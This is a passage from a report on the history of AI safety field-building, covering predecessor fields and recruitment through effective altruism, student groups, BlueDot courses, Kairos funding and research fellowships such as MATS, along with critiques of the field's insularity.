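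Competition for places has since become much stiffer. In 2019, more than 130 people applied for 30 places (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity*, 2019). For 2026, the center chose 25 fellows from more than 270 applicants, or about one in eleven (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). It also counted over 330 alumni in the 2025 source.

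Another programme, GIBACHT, works mainly with countries whose health systems are less prepared for an outbreak. *The GIBACHT fellowship* reports that 109 fellows from 26 countries, in seven cohorts, wrote 70 case studies. Many fellows later used their case studies to teach at home or set up local training in countries such as Pakistan and Ghana. In Han's terms this is organising, because the fellows pass the training on.

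These programmes mostly reach people who are already interested in biosecurity. *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula* (Lee, Chen and Marwaha, 2023) makes this criticism of ELBI and the Council on Strategic Risks' Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons. Most students who use biotechnology in a laboratory may never take a biosecurity course, and the mandatory ethics training in American graduate programmes doesn't require one.

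About 300 people attended a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. The organisers tried to correct the original guest list by bringing in a younger cohort. ISAAA AfriCenter, a biotechnology information centre in Nairobi, reported that this cohort consisted of sixty "next-generation leaders".

### Nanotechnology's quarrel with chemistry

Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, argued for molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined tiny "assemblers" that would bond atoms together one at a time and could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might spread out of control. The same year, Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. The institute brought followers together through newsletters and conferences.

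Nanotechnology's following never became a research field. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes steady advocacy since the mid-1980s by small numbers of people, who attracted little funding or scientific attention. The analysis, which covers nanotechnology together with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), suggests that advocates damaged their own prospects by seeking a popular audience before they had done much technical work and by writing dismissively about the established sciences closest to theirs. Chemists resented the attention that assemblers were getting, and some wrongly suspected that it brought in large sums of money. The chemists then worked to keep the newcomers out.

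This mattered for recruitment because chemistry departments had the students, laboratories and grants. A student inspired by *Engines of Creation* needed a supervisor, who might think the idea was nonsense. Drexler's main technical book, *Nanosystems*, came out in 1992, six years after that popular book. When the American government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, the money went largely to chemistry and materials science. Drexler had little part in the programme, although he had helped to make the word "nanotechnology" famous.

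Muehlhauser is very uncertain that the quarrel made much difference. Assemblers may be infeasible, in which case a more civil debate would not have produced a field. The evidence of organised exclusion is much more detailed for cryonics than for nanotechnology, and the cryonics evidence comes from a cryonicist's account of blocked promotions and society memberships. Nanotechnology probably lost some recruits because of the quarrel, but doubts about feasibility were probably the bigger obstacle.

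### The Singularity Institute's summer programmes

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with two backers in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In its first decade it resembled the nanotechnology movement. It wrote mostly for a general audience, published little in journals, and was often scathing about academic AI research. From 2006 Yudkowsky posted hundreds of essays on probability, bias and the dangers of advanced AI, many of which became the core reading of LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. Reading them all amounted to taking a long course and required considerable patience.

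The institute recruited from these readers. Anna Salamon, who helped run its programmes, wrote that fifteen of them spent the summer of 2009 in a big house in Santa Clara, California, working on projects to reduce catastrophic risks. They learned by arguing with one another and trying to write something useful. The institute then took visiting fellows year-round. The Center for Applied Rationality, an offshoot founded in 2012, taught reasoning techniques at short workshops, and from 2015 it helped MIRI run a more mathematical summer programme of about three weeks.

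These programmes reached dozens of people and selected heavily for those who already liked Yudkowsky's way of thinking. Some recruits became influential. Luke Muehlhauser arrived in 2011, was running the institute by the end of that year, and later moved to Open Philanthropy, where he wrote the study of early fields. But a few prominent alumni can't show how well the programmes worked, since people willing to move into a shared house to discuss AI risk might have taken up the subject anyway.

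### Effective altruism brings students and money

Effective altruism gave AI safety a much larger pool of students to recruit from. The movement took shape at Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours began in 2011 and applied the same reasoning to career advice. Students at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Yale and many other universities formed effective altruism groups.

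Most early members joined out of concern about global poverty. The groups' introductory courses usually began with charity and cost-effectiveness, went on to animal welfare and the long-term future, and reached AI towards the end. A student who accepted the argument at each step might end up considering retraining in machine learning. 80,000 Hours offered career guides, a podcast and individual advice for anyone considering it. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, estimated that effective altruism had roughly 7,000 active members in 2020, of whom only a minority worked on AI.

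This resembles the late conversions that Munson found among anti-abortion activists. Effective altruists put more weight on explicit argument, but a student still heard the case for taking AI risk seriously among friends who had mostly accepted it. The movement also supplied the money. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund, made AI risk a priority in the mid-2010s and soon became the field's largest donor. By then a student could hear about AI risk, get advice and apply for a grant entirely through effective altruist organisations. This route was efficient for people who shared the movement's outlook but less open to others.

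Relations with mainstream AI researchers improved at about the same time, which had never happened in nanotechnology. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument an academic form. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought academic and industry researchers together in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Elon Musk then gave it $10 million, much of which went to university research. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described accidents that existing methods might cause. A doctoral student could now work on safety without having to defend Yudkowsky's essays to a supervisor. Rapid progress in AI also helped by making the subject seem less far-fetched.

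The institute held its next conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, a site it chose to recall the 1975 meeting. The participants agreed on 23 principles, but this time there was no federal committee to turn them into rules.

### A funder studies earlier fields

That April, Muehlhauser published the study of early field growth for Open Philanthropy. It was the clearest example yet of a major funder in this area using history to plan its grants. The announcement, *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017), lists eight cases. They were bioethics, geriatrics, cryonics, nanotechnology and four movements: environmentalism, animal advocacy, the conservative legal movement and neoliberalism (the revival of free-market economics).

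Muehlhauser looked for cases in existing collections on the history of philanthropy, asked colleagues for suggestions, and favoured those that resembled the AI risk field of mid-2016 and had good sources. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others more quickly and impressionistically. He wanted to spend under ten hours on the conservative legal movement and relied mainly on one book he admired. For the whole project, he read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories.

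The main finding was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods and that these "often work". For a research field, these methods include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. For an advocacy movement, they include student clubs, local gatherings and popular media. Fields otherwise differed greatly in who paid for them, how actively donors steered them, and how much of their growth came from outside events.

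Bioethics is the most striking success. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, the share of schools requiring one was 84%. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, probably played a major role. Doctors had neglected the subject, so theologians and philosophers at new centres became the experts whom courts and commissions consulted. By contrast, molecular biologists kept control of their own ethical problem and settled it in days at Asilomar in the 1970s, which left outsiders far less room to build a profession around it.

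The conservative legal movement offered closer lessons for training. Henry Manne, who promoted the economic analysis of law, raised money for seminars that taught economics to judges, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Manne also ran a fellowship that put economics students through law school, and 16 of its 33 fellows got academic posts. The Federalist Society, which conservative law students founded in the early 1980s, held debates and gave members contacts and practice at leading groups.

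The study can't show how often the obvious methods work. Muehlhauser didn't choose cases for their success, but some of the collections he drew on were compiled that way, including one titled "Philanthropy's Success Stories". Good histories also tend to cover fields that survived, so a foundation that funded fellowships in a forgotten subject is unlikely to appear in either kind of source. Cryonics and nanotechnology help a little because they grew slowly, but two weak cases out of eight aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. The study is better evidence that fellowships and centres can build a field than that they are likely to.

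The study's effect is also hard to judge. Open Philanthropy had already given $5.5 million to start a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley in 2016, before the report came out. In 2018 it chose seven doctoral students in machine learning for the first class of a new AI fellowship. The fellowship fits Muehlhauser's list of obvious methods and his warning about quarrelling with scientists in neighbouring fields, but a funder with no interest in history might have done the same.

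### AI Safety Camp and the first courses

A group of volunteers, including Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, started AI Safety Camp for students who wanted to try AI safety research but had no mentor, and whom doctoral fellowships did not help. Participants formed small teams around a research question, prepared online for several weeks, and then worked together in person for about ten days. The first camp met on Gran Canaria in April 2018, and the early camps took two or three dozen people each. Participants learned mainly by doing research, with some help from more experienced researchers. The results varied, as expected given the participants' inexperience and the short time they had together, but participants found out whether they liked the work and whom they might work with next.

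Teaching the basics to more people took longer. A volunteer project called RAISE tried to produce an online course in AI safety and closed in 2019. In 2021 the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, had more success with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course with a curriculum written by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Participants read for an hour or two each week and then met online in small groups with a facilitator. They spent seven weeks on how AGI might develop, why training might give it goals that nobody intended, the main proposals for preventing this, and AI governance, and then did a project.

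Ngo wrote in late 2021 that the latest round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, ten times as many participants as the Santa Clara house in 2009. Participants had to commit much less, since they could join from home and drop out without telling anybody. But other groups could easily copy the format, because the reading list was public and facilitators needed only modest experience. The organisers later founded BlueDot Impact.

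### The field around 2021

About 300 people were probably working full time on AI safety in 2021. That figure is a rough extrapolation from 2022, when the researcher Stephen McAleese counted about 300 people in technical research and another 100 in governance and related work. 80,000 Hours also estimated about 400 for that year, with a range of 200 to 1,000. Much of the uncertainty is about whom to include. These counts leave out most academics who studied the reliability or fairness of existing AI systems, who would have outnumbered the people counted.

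A large share of the 300 worked in or near San Francisco, Oxford and London. Some were at AI companies, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Others worked at university centres in Berkeley and Oxford or at non-profits such as MIRI. Many had come through effective altruism. About 70% of respondents to the movement's surveys were men, most were white, and the typical respondent was in their twenties. 80,000 Hours estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, roughly what Toma estimated for private nuclear philanthropy. Much of the AI money came from one foundation. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX became a second large source of money and then collapsed.

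A single round of the Cambridge course had 150 participants, about half the size of the whole field. Organisers could add discussion groups within weeks, but training an experienced mentor took years, and most employers hired only a few people at a time.

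## Student groups and introductory courses since 2022

Students on other campuses soon copied the Cambridge course of 2021. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative started in 2022, and groups at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley grew out of small circles that met to read papers. Kairos, an American non-profit that funds and advises such groups, says there are now nearly 100. BlueDot Impact, which the Cambridge organisers founded, teaches much the same material online to the applicants it accepts.

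### A student group's year

Student organisers start preparing for the autumn term during the summer. In 2026, they had to apply by 28 July for autumn support from Pathfinder, Kairos's programme for student organisers. The application took about an hour and included recording spoken answers to two questions. At the University of Virginia, the Virginia AI Security Initiative offered dinner at an interest meeting on 26 August and took applications until 6 September for separate introductory courses on AI safety and AI policy.

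Georgia Tech's group has described its methods in unusual detail. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues advise other organisers to get onto every mailing list they can and to put up posters at the start of the year, when students join clubs. They also warn that a student with a prestigious career already planned may lose interest over a typo, a broken QR code or food that doesn't turn up.

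Applicants choose a technical or a policy course. The technical course began as a shortened version of BlueDot's and lasts six weeks, with a weekly discussion of set readings. The organisers think discussion works best with five or six people, but they recommend starting a technical group with ten to twelve because so many drop out. The organisers also held eight talks by outside speakers during the year. In the spring, a typical talk drew about 45 people in person and ten online, and gave curious students an easy way to approach an organiser.

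Individual meetings come next, and the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative calls them "probably your most underused tool". Its leaders hold about four a week with newcomers. People considering a career change usually have particular doubts, which a lecturer can't address without knowing them. Yixiong Hao, one of the directors, had dinner with Parv Mahajan and brought him into the organising team about a week later. Mahajan went on to a research fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. The method resembles the recruitment through personal ties that McAdam described in his study of Freedom Summer.

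Some participants then try research. According to Georgia Tech's news service, Ishan Khire, a first-year computer science student, went to one general meeting, took the course, and through people he met there began working with a computing faculty member on predicting protein structure. Organisers also recommend promising members for research fellowships. In 2025-26 they took some to Washington to learn about policy and others to a conference in Berkeley on controlling AI systems.

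Finally, the group has to replace its own leaders. Candidates spend a two-week trial doing routine jobs, such as the logistics of course applications, while the leaders watch who answers quickly and finishes what they start. Each new organiser then meets an experienced one for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. Khire also took this route, and by July 2026 was first author of the group's review of the year.

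### Kairos and the groups' money

Club dues can't cover students' trips to Washington, and until 2025 Open Philanthropy funded many organisers directly. Meanwhile, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups, developed a mentoring scheme for organisers. Kairos started in 2024 to take over that scheme and SPAR, a part-time research fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave it $886,285 for advising, workshops and mentoring for AI safety groups. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its own programme and passed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos. The foundation said it preferred to hand off small grants when it could, but had not previously seen a clear candidate to take these on.

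Through Pathfinder, organisers can get money for expenses ranging from computing time to pizza, and graduate students can also get a stipend for their hours. Each new organiser has a mentor, who has usually run a university group for at least a year. According to Kairos, the two have an hour-long call each week for three weeks, then talk every month or two. Past participants can apply for funding without a mentor.

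In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its staff has grown from three in January to 12, and it wants 18 by the end of the year. Pathfinder has gone from 15 organisers per semester to more than 100. According to a Kairos job advert, $9.5 million of the money is for Pathfinder. That would be about $47,500 a year for each of 100 groups, though some of it presumably pays for staff and events. The advert gives the number of groups as "nearly 100", but so did a Kairos advert about a year earlier, so either the number has levelled off or Kairos hasn't updated it.

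Kairos plans to use the new money to start groups at more top universities and pay regional organisers who each look after several campuses. It also reports that about 80 people have taken full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It counted them by having an AI agent search for past participants and then checking each result by hand. That is a reasonable way to count jobs, and Kairos calls the total conservative. Kairos also argues that it caused a large share of these jobs, citing surveys before and after the programmes and noting that many of these people had dealt with no other AI safety programme. This argument is weaker, because someone who found Kairos first might have found another programme a few months later.

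Kairos now thinks that its most promising participants start to have an impact in five to nine months, down from its 2024 guess of one to three years. It attributes most of the change to a stronger sense of urgency, and says that some people have dropped out of university to work on AI safety. Student groups already lose their leaders to graduation, and may now lose the best ones sooner.

The groups also depend heavily on one foundation, Coefficient Giving, much as the campus groups of the 1980s depended on the Union of Concerned Scientists. If the foundation changed its priorities, a group could still read papers together, but it would struggle to keep its mentors, trips and stipends.

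### BlueDot's courses

Most people who start with BlueDot take its free AGI Strategy course, which takes 25 hours over either five days or five weeks. For each unit, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with a facilitator, according to BlueDot's *AGI Strategy*. They can go on to courses in technical AI safety, governance or biosecurity.

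BlueDot teaches far more people than a campus could. It taught 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and now reports a total of 12,000. BlueDot's *About us* lists 20 staff, $71 million raised and $12.6 million awarded in grants. In an earlier post, BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full time on AI safety and said that the world needed 100,000 by 2030. Teaching people by video call will not create that many jobs, which may be one reason BlueDot now also pays people to change careers and start organisations.

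Like a good campus organiser, BlueDot looks for talent while it teaches. According to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, staff on the technical course watch for promising participants and introduce them to employers and to the directors of research fellowships. BlueDot differs from campus groups mainly in how people find it. It has bought advertisements on LinkedIn, Reddit and other sites, so many of its participants have no friend in the field and no local group to return to.

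Keeping participants is hard. On BlueDot's alignment course that began in June 2024, 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% handed in a project, up from 36% on the previous course. Judges rated just over half of those projects as high quality, so about 28% of participants produced one. BlueDot thought participants had learned the main techniques well. It rated its own teaching of skills such as critical thinking "okay, but not excellent", and suggested that the discussions gave participants little direct practice in them.

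BlueDot also says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. The figure is hard to use without knowing who counts as a graduate, what makes a role impactful and how many already had such a role.

BlueDot's staff analyzed one course from 2022 more carefully. Of the 342 people they had accepted, 18 were already working on AI safety. By early 2024 the staff counted 123 who were doing so more or less full time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had not, and the staff believed that most of them would not have entered it without the course.

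Thirty-six percent of participants were working in the field, but the staff estimated that the course had changed the direction of no more than about 6%. That estimate is based on career plans and alumni's memories, with no comparison group, and covers two years in which ChatGPT drew many people to the subject. It also leaves out any help the course gave the 85 in finding work sooner. Still, the course cost £440 per participant, or about £150,000 in all. If it brought in only five people who would otherwise have done something else, it cost £30,000 for each of them, which is cheap compared with most ways of training a researcher.

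### Georgia Tech's results in 2025-26

The Georgia Tech group received 359 applications for its four courses that year and accepted about 169 people.

| Course | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted | In person / online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | about 58 | 39% | 28 / 30 |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | about 22 | 23% | 5 / 17 |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 77% | 50 / 18 |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 78% | 11 / 10 |

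The group was much easier to get into in the spring than in the autumn, because it had similar capacity and fewer than half as many applicants. It reports missing several excellent people in the autumn for lack of room. Only 70 of the 169 participants were undergraduates. Another 72 were studying for a master's degree or a doctorate, and 27 were not students.

By the end, the technical discussion groups were about half their original size, while the policy groups had kept about 85% of their participants. If everyone who was accepted also started, roughly 100 people finished. Many participants stopped attending or doing the readings, while others were extremely engaged. The organizing group doesn't know for certain why the policy groups kept more of their participants. Its policy courses were much smaller, and in the autumn much more selective, so the difference may have little to do with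 the subject.

The group also reports that more than 15 members obtained paid fellowships or full-time roles. Dividing 15 by 169 would not give the course's success rate, because the 15 are members of the group and many of them are probably not among the 169. Mahajan, for example, was already an organiser in 2024-25, so his job at METR can't be a result of a course he might have taken the following year. Most of those who took the spring course had also had little time to apply for anything before the group published its figures in July.

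The 15 outcomes also vary widely. The listed destinations include METR, Anthropic's research fellowship, the Horizon Institute's policy fellowship, the Georgia House of Representatives and "many SPAR streams", which are part-time projects. In a simple count, a summer of part-time research would carry the same weight as a permanent job.

The total of 15 also doesn't distinguish cases where the group probably made most of the difference from cases where the person may well have succeeded without it. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student in computer science, credits the group with helping him apply successfully to MATS. But he was already a researcher, who recruits undergraduates from the group for his own projects and calls it "a third lab", and he may well have found his way to MATS anyway.

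Calculating a proper success rate would require data on the later careers of everyone who started in one semester and of similar people who didn't. Such a comparison may be possible at Georgia Tech, which turned away about 164 people in the autumn, including some strong applicants it had no room for. Comparing accepted and rejected borderline applicants a year or two later would give better evidence of the course's effect than success stories, unless many of those rejected joined in the spring.

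The group calls 2025-26 an outlier year, and groups with disappointing years have less reason to publish their figures, so these figures can't be assumed to be typical. A rough estimate from the year before is probably a better guide to how the course works. It suggests that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, but more than 90% of engaged members had taken the course. The course therefore mainly helps organisers and newcomers find each other.

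### What happened after the course

Organisers had the most trouble helping people who finished the course and wanted to do more. Few were ready for a competitive research fellowship, and few professors at Georgia Tech worked on AI safety.

The group first set up self-study cohorts to work through the materials of ARENA, a demanding programme in the engineering skills behind AI safety research, and offered mentoring to anyone who asked. The first eight people joined in the spring of 2025, and most of them planned careers in the field. By the summer of 2026 about 40 had taken part, and only two were still working with the group. Some of the others may have learned a good deal and gone elsewhere, but the organisers concluded that a hard curriculum needs more contact than they had provided, and closed the cohorts. They now run workshops of two or three hours, each on a single topic, and 22 people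 came to one on AI security.

The organisers also sorted participants into teams, gave them project ideas and acted as mentors themselves. They expect two of the six projects to lead to something publishable, both far behind schedule. Participants and organisers blamed a lack of time. The organisers also noticed that agreeing to a project took no effort, so it attracted people who later did little. In another attempt, they asked participants to pick mentors from SPAR's listings, propose ideas and spend a week or two on a trial. They offered to help participants contact the mentors, but nobody went on to pursue a project independently.

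The organisers are not sure that this needs solving. They suggest that the difficulty "may be a feature, not a bug", since people will have to show initiative at some point to be useful. But the group has too few mentors, which gives it a reason to favour this view, and a first-year student who can't design a research project alone may lack experience rather than initiative. At the University of Chicago, experienced organisers manage beginners' projects. One organiser judged this successful overall, although most teams still needed some outside advice.

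Georgia Tech's group has had more success with professors. It met about eight new ones during the year, which led to several projects. More than six have promised, so far only verbally, to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of computing has approved the idea. If the centre opens, it could supply the mentors that the projects lacked.

### Whether the groups reward agreement

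A group that exists to move students into a field has a reason to persuade them that the field matters. The best-known academic criticism is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published in *First Monday* in 2024. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed worked with the other researchers, hosted a talk on the project while it was in progress.

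Ahmed and colleagues apply the idea of an epistemic community, which Haas used for expert advisers, to AI safety. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and trace this through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. In a summary of a later talk by Ahmed, UC Santa Cruz (2025) asks how speculation about artificial general intelligence became something policymakers and news media treat as inevitable. The podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* more bluntly describes a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency.

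The description fits the student groups quite well. The same few organisations supply the reading list, the mentor, the grant and often the first job, so a student who doubts the basic argument has less to gain from staying. But the study analyses how the community works, not whether students reason worse after passing through it. Members of any profession share assumptions and train their own successors, so the criticism holds only if these particular assumptions are poorly supported or the groups discourage people from questioning them.

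Eric Drexler, whose nanotechnology movement had its own trouble with outside experts, thinks that studies of AI safety assume any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal, with a single viewpoint and a drive to survive. He thinks this assumption "approaches dogma". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues more broadly that researchers worried about AI escaped academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

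People who recruit for the field were making the second claim themselves by 2023. They warned that many organisers were not experts and could repeat arguments that impress beginners but that specialists would call flawed. Participants might skim the readings, go along with the facilitator and leave with the conclusion but not the reasoning.

The programmes' own accounts of their teaching give this worry some support. When BlueDot reviewed its 2024 course, it counted it as a failure that participants often didn't grasp the importance of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot wanted them to work on. It had tried to correct this by steering their projects. Any course needs an aim, but BlueDot judged this one partly by whether participants came to agree with it. Georgia Tech's organisers look for newcomers who change their minds when the evidence changes, which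 should favour independent thinkers. But they also spend most of their time on a few highly motivated members, and have noticed that nearly everyone who stayed in the field showed interest early. A student who needs a year of argument before being convinced would probably get fewer individual meetings with them.

Defenders of the field can reply that its members disagree a great deal. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. When BlueDot redesigned its courses in 2025, it spoke to more than 50 experts, whose proposals ranged from central government control of AI training to fully decentralised development. Students who hear both proposals will learn that experts disagree about the remedy, but they may hear less from people who doubt that the danger is serious.

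Organisers have proposed that facilitators open a discussion by asking someone to summarise an argument, then ask for the strongest case against it. They have also proposed that groups read together during the meeting, so that people respond to the text and not to the facilitator's account of it. Georgia Tech is considering shared reading, mainly because so many participants arrived without having done the reading. It is also moving its curriculum away from technical papers and towards strategy and the reasons to care about AI safety. Many students will find that easier to follow, but the change could make deference worse, because students can check a technical result for themselves more easily than a forecast about AI.

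Another objection is that even if the danger is real, recruitment may not reduce it. A reader commenting on the announcement of Kairos's $50 million grant asked how Kairos would make sure that the people it trained didn't help AI companies move faster. A student organiser who doesn't work for Kairos answered that it screens applicants for concern about the risks and helps them think about whether to work at such a company. The organiser added that AI safety has so few researchers that gaining one would probably be worth accidentally training one person who went on to make AI more capable.

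The reader was not satisfied. Suppose that companies need one safety researcher for every nine people who make their models more capable, and that high salaries already attract plenty of people to capabilities work. Training equal numbers of both would then give the companies the safety researchers they lacked, and could speed them up. Whether it would depends on whether a lack of safety work is holding the companies back, and neither side offered evidence on that. The reader wanted a robust programme to encourage people to leave jobs in which they thought they were making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of doing this.

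## Research and policy fellowships since 2021

Georgia Tech's organisers had trouble helping students who finished a course and wanted to do research, because few people on campus could supervise them. Research fellowships address this by bringing newcomers to mentors or connecting them online. The best-known is MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), which started in late 2021. By August 2026 it counted 631 alumni, and it takes about 300 new fellows a year.

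### Twelve weeks at MATS

The next MATS fellows will start on 19 January 2027 and work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares applying with looking for a doctoral supervisor. Applicants first choose among seven tracks, such as empirical research, policy and biosecurity. Those who advance apply to "streams", each of which follows the research agenda of one or more mentors. Applicants and streams rank each other, and a matching process gives each successful applicant a single offer.

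A MATS fellow now gets a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all, up from $15,000 in summer 2026. The programme also provides travel, housing, an office, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. The computing budget, which pays for running and training AI models, has grown much faster. It was $12,000 for the whole programme in summer 2026, according to MATS. Fellows on technical tracks can now spend up to $16,000 a month, two and a half times their monthly stipend.

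Mentors are working researchers at AI companies, non-profits and government institutes, and most have little time to spare. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. *Advice for budding research managers*, which draws on six months as a research manager, gives a default of 30 minutes a week, spent only on the past week's research and the next week's tasks. Mentors differ a lot, so both figures may be right for some of them. In one large stream described in MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows meet their mentors and collaborators weekly, and some teams also meet daily without a mentor. Each project in the stream has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions.

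Because mentors have so little time, each fellow also works with a research manager. In *About my Job*, a manager from the London office describes meeting each fellow for about half an hour a week, then spending roughly another hour working on the fellow's behalf. In the meeting, they go over results, look for flaws in the next experiment, set goals for the week and decide what to ask the mentor. The manager might also comment on a draft, hold a mock interview or fix a problem with computing access. This manager, who had spent ten years as a product manager for financial software, often did not need deep technical knowledge but had more trouble disagreeing with fellows. A fellow who gets too much support and too little criticism early on can end up running uninformative experiments.

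Fellows usually settle on a project with their mentor in the first few weeks and submit a research plan about halfway through. At the end they present a poster at a symposium for people in the field. Fellows also share meals and housing, as MATS describes, and give one another short talks every week. Frickel and Gross thought a new research movement needs this kind of local meeting place, and fellows seem to value it. In the winter of 2023-24, MATS found that 38% of its fellows considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme, so most valued another part more.

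After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for an extension of six or twelve months, which now pays $7,680 a month. Around three-quarters of each cohort stay on. MATS decides who can stay based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's research plan and poster. MATS estimates that extensions make up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme.

In 2026 MATS also began offering a salaried residency of six months to two years to researchers with their own long-term agendas. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an independent directory, lists pay of $155,000 to $285,000 a year and an intake of up to 30 residents a year. Like the arms-control fellowships of the 1980s, MATS relies on other organisations to employ the people it trains. The residency delays the need for another employer by up to two years, and one of its three tracks helps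 residents start organisations that might employ others.

### How MATS chooses mentors

Whoever chooses the mentors largely decides what newcomers will study. For the winter of 2024-25, 87 researchers applied to be MATS mentors and requested 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have 80 places. It described its solution as a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. MATS staff oversee each step but do not need to be experts in every kind of safety research.

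MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 were available. These 12 worked at safety non-profits, policy institutes, grant-making organisations and the safety teams of AI companies. Each rated the applicants whose work they knew, and the median applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some applicants between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected its advisers might share a bias.

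MATS did not publish the advisers' names. One commenter on its account objected that the percentages of advisers from each kind of organisation gave outsiders no basis for trusting the result, and that naming the advisers would make them accountable. Anonymity is useful because an adviser may have to give a low rating to a colleague whose help they will need next year, but MATS could name the advisers without revealing who rated whom.

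By September 2026, MATS's process for selecting mentors had become more formal. Its job advert *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) describes a standing committee and outside advisers. The manager will combine their views with fellows' ratings of returning mentors and the later careers of those mentors' fellows. The manager will also propose how many fellows each mentor and research agenda should get, and MATS's leaders will approve the plan. The advert calls this close to grant-making, which seems right. A foundation that funds a research agenda pays for some of an established researcher's time, while MATS can give the same agenda several new researchers every few months.

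### Remote, residential and company programmes

SPAR, the part-time fellowship that Kairos took over in 2024, is a much smaller commitment than MATS. Participants work remotely with a mentor for three months and can keep a job or stay at university. The format is also easy to expand. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects and called this the largest round any AI safety research fellowship had run. Its mentors came from organizations including Google DeepMind, RAND, the UK's AI Security Institute and MATS. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* reports that most projects lead to a paper, but does not say how many of those papers outside reviewers have accepted.

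SPAR participants spend less time with each other and with their mentors than participants in full-time programmes do. Someone who gets stuck while working on their project after work can't ask the person at the next desk. The mentor also learns less about how the participant works, so an employer probably learns less from a SPAR reference than from one from a full-time programme.

Astra fellows spend five months at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organisations in Berkeley, and receive $8,400 a month. The total, $42,000, is more than twice the stipend for the basic MATS programme. The fellowship is for people moving into full-time safety work or starting an organisation, and they work among possible colleagues, funders and employers. But each place is expensive to fund, and five months in California is difficult for people with children or a job they can't leave for that long.

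Several other programmes lie between these two. Pivotal runs nine weeks of mentored AI safety research in London and pays a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. About 70% of its recent fellows went on to extensions of up to six months. LASR Labs, also in London, puts fellows into small teams that take one project through to publication. AI Safety Camp brought its teams together on Gran Canaria for ten days in 2018. It now runs online for three months, and teams join projects that the organisers have already selected.

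| Programme | Basic length | Place | How participants work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | Berkeley or London | Full time, usually on their own project with a mentor |
| Astra | Five months | Berkeley | Full time, among safety organisations |
| Pivotal | Nine weeks | London | Full time, usually writing a paper or report |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | Small teams |
| SPAR | Three months | Online | Part time, with a mentor |
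| AI Safety Camp | Three months | Online | Teams on selected projects |

AI companies run programmes too. Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program do safety research with the company's researchers as mentors. In late 2026 the company also advertised the Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. A company fellowship is a big advantage for someone who wants to work at that company, because fellows get advice from people who train the most advanced models and a possible employer sees their work first-hand.

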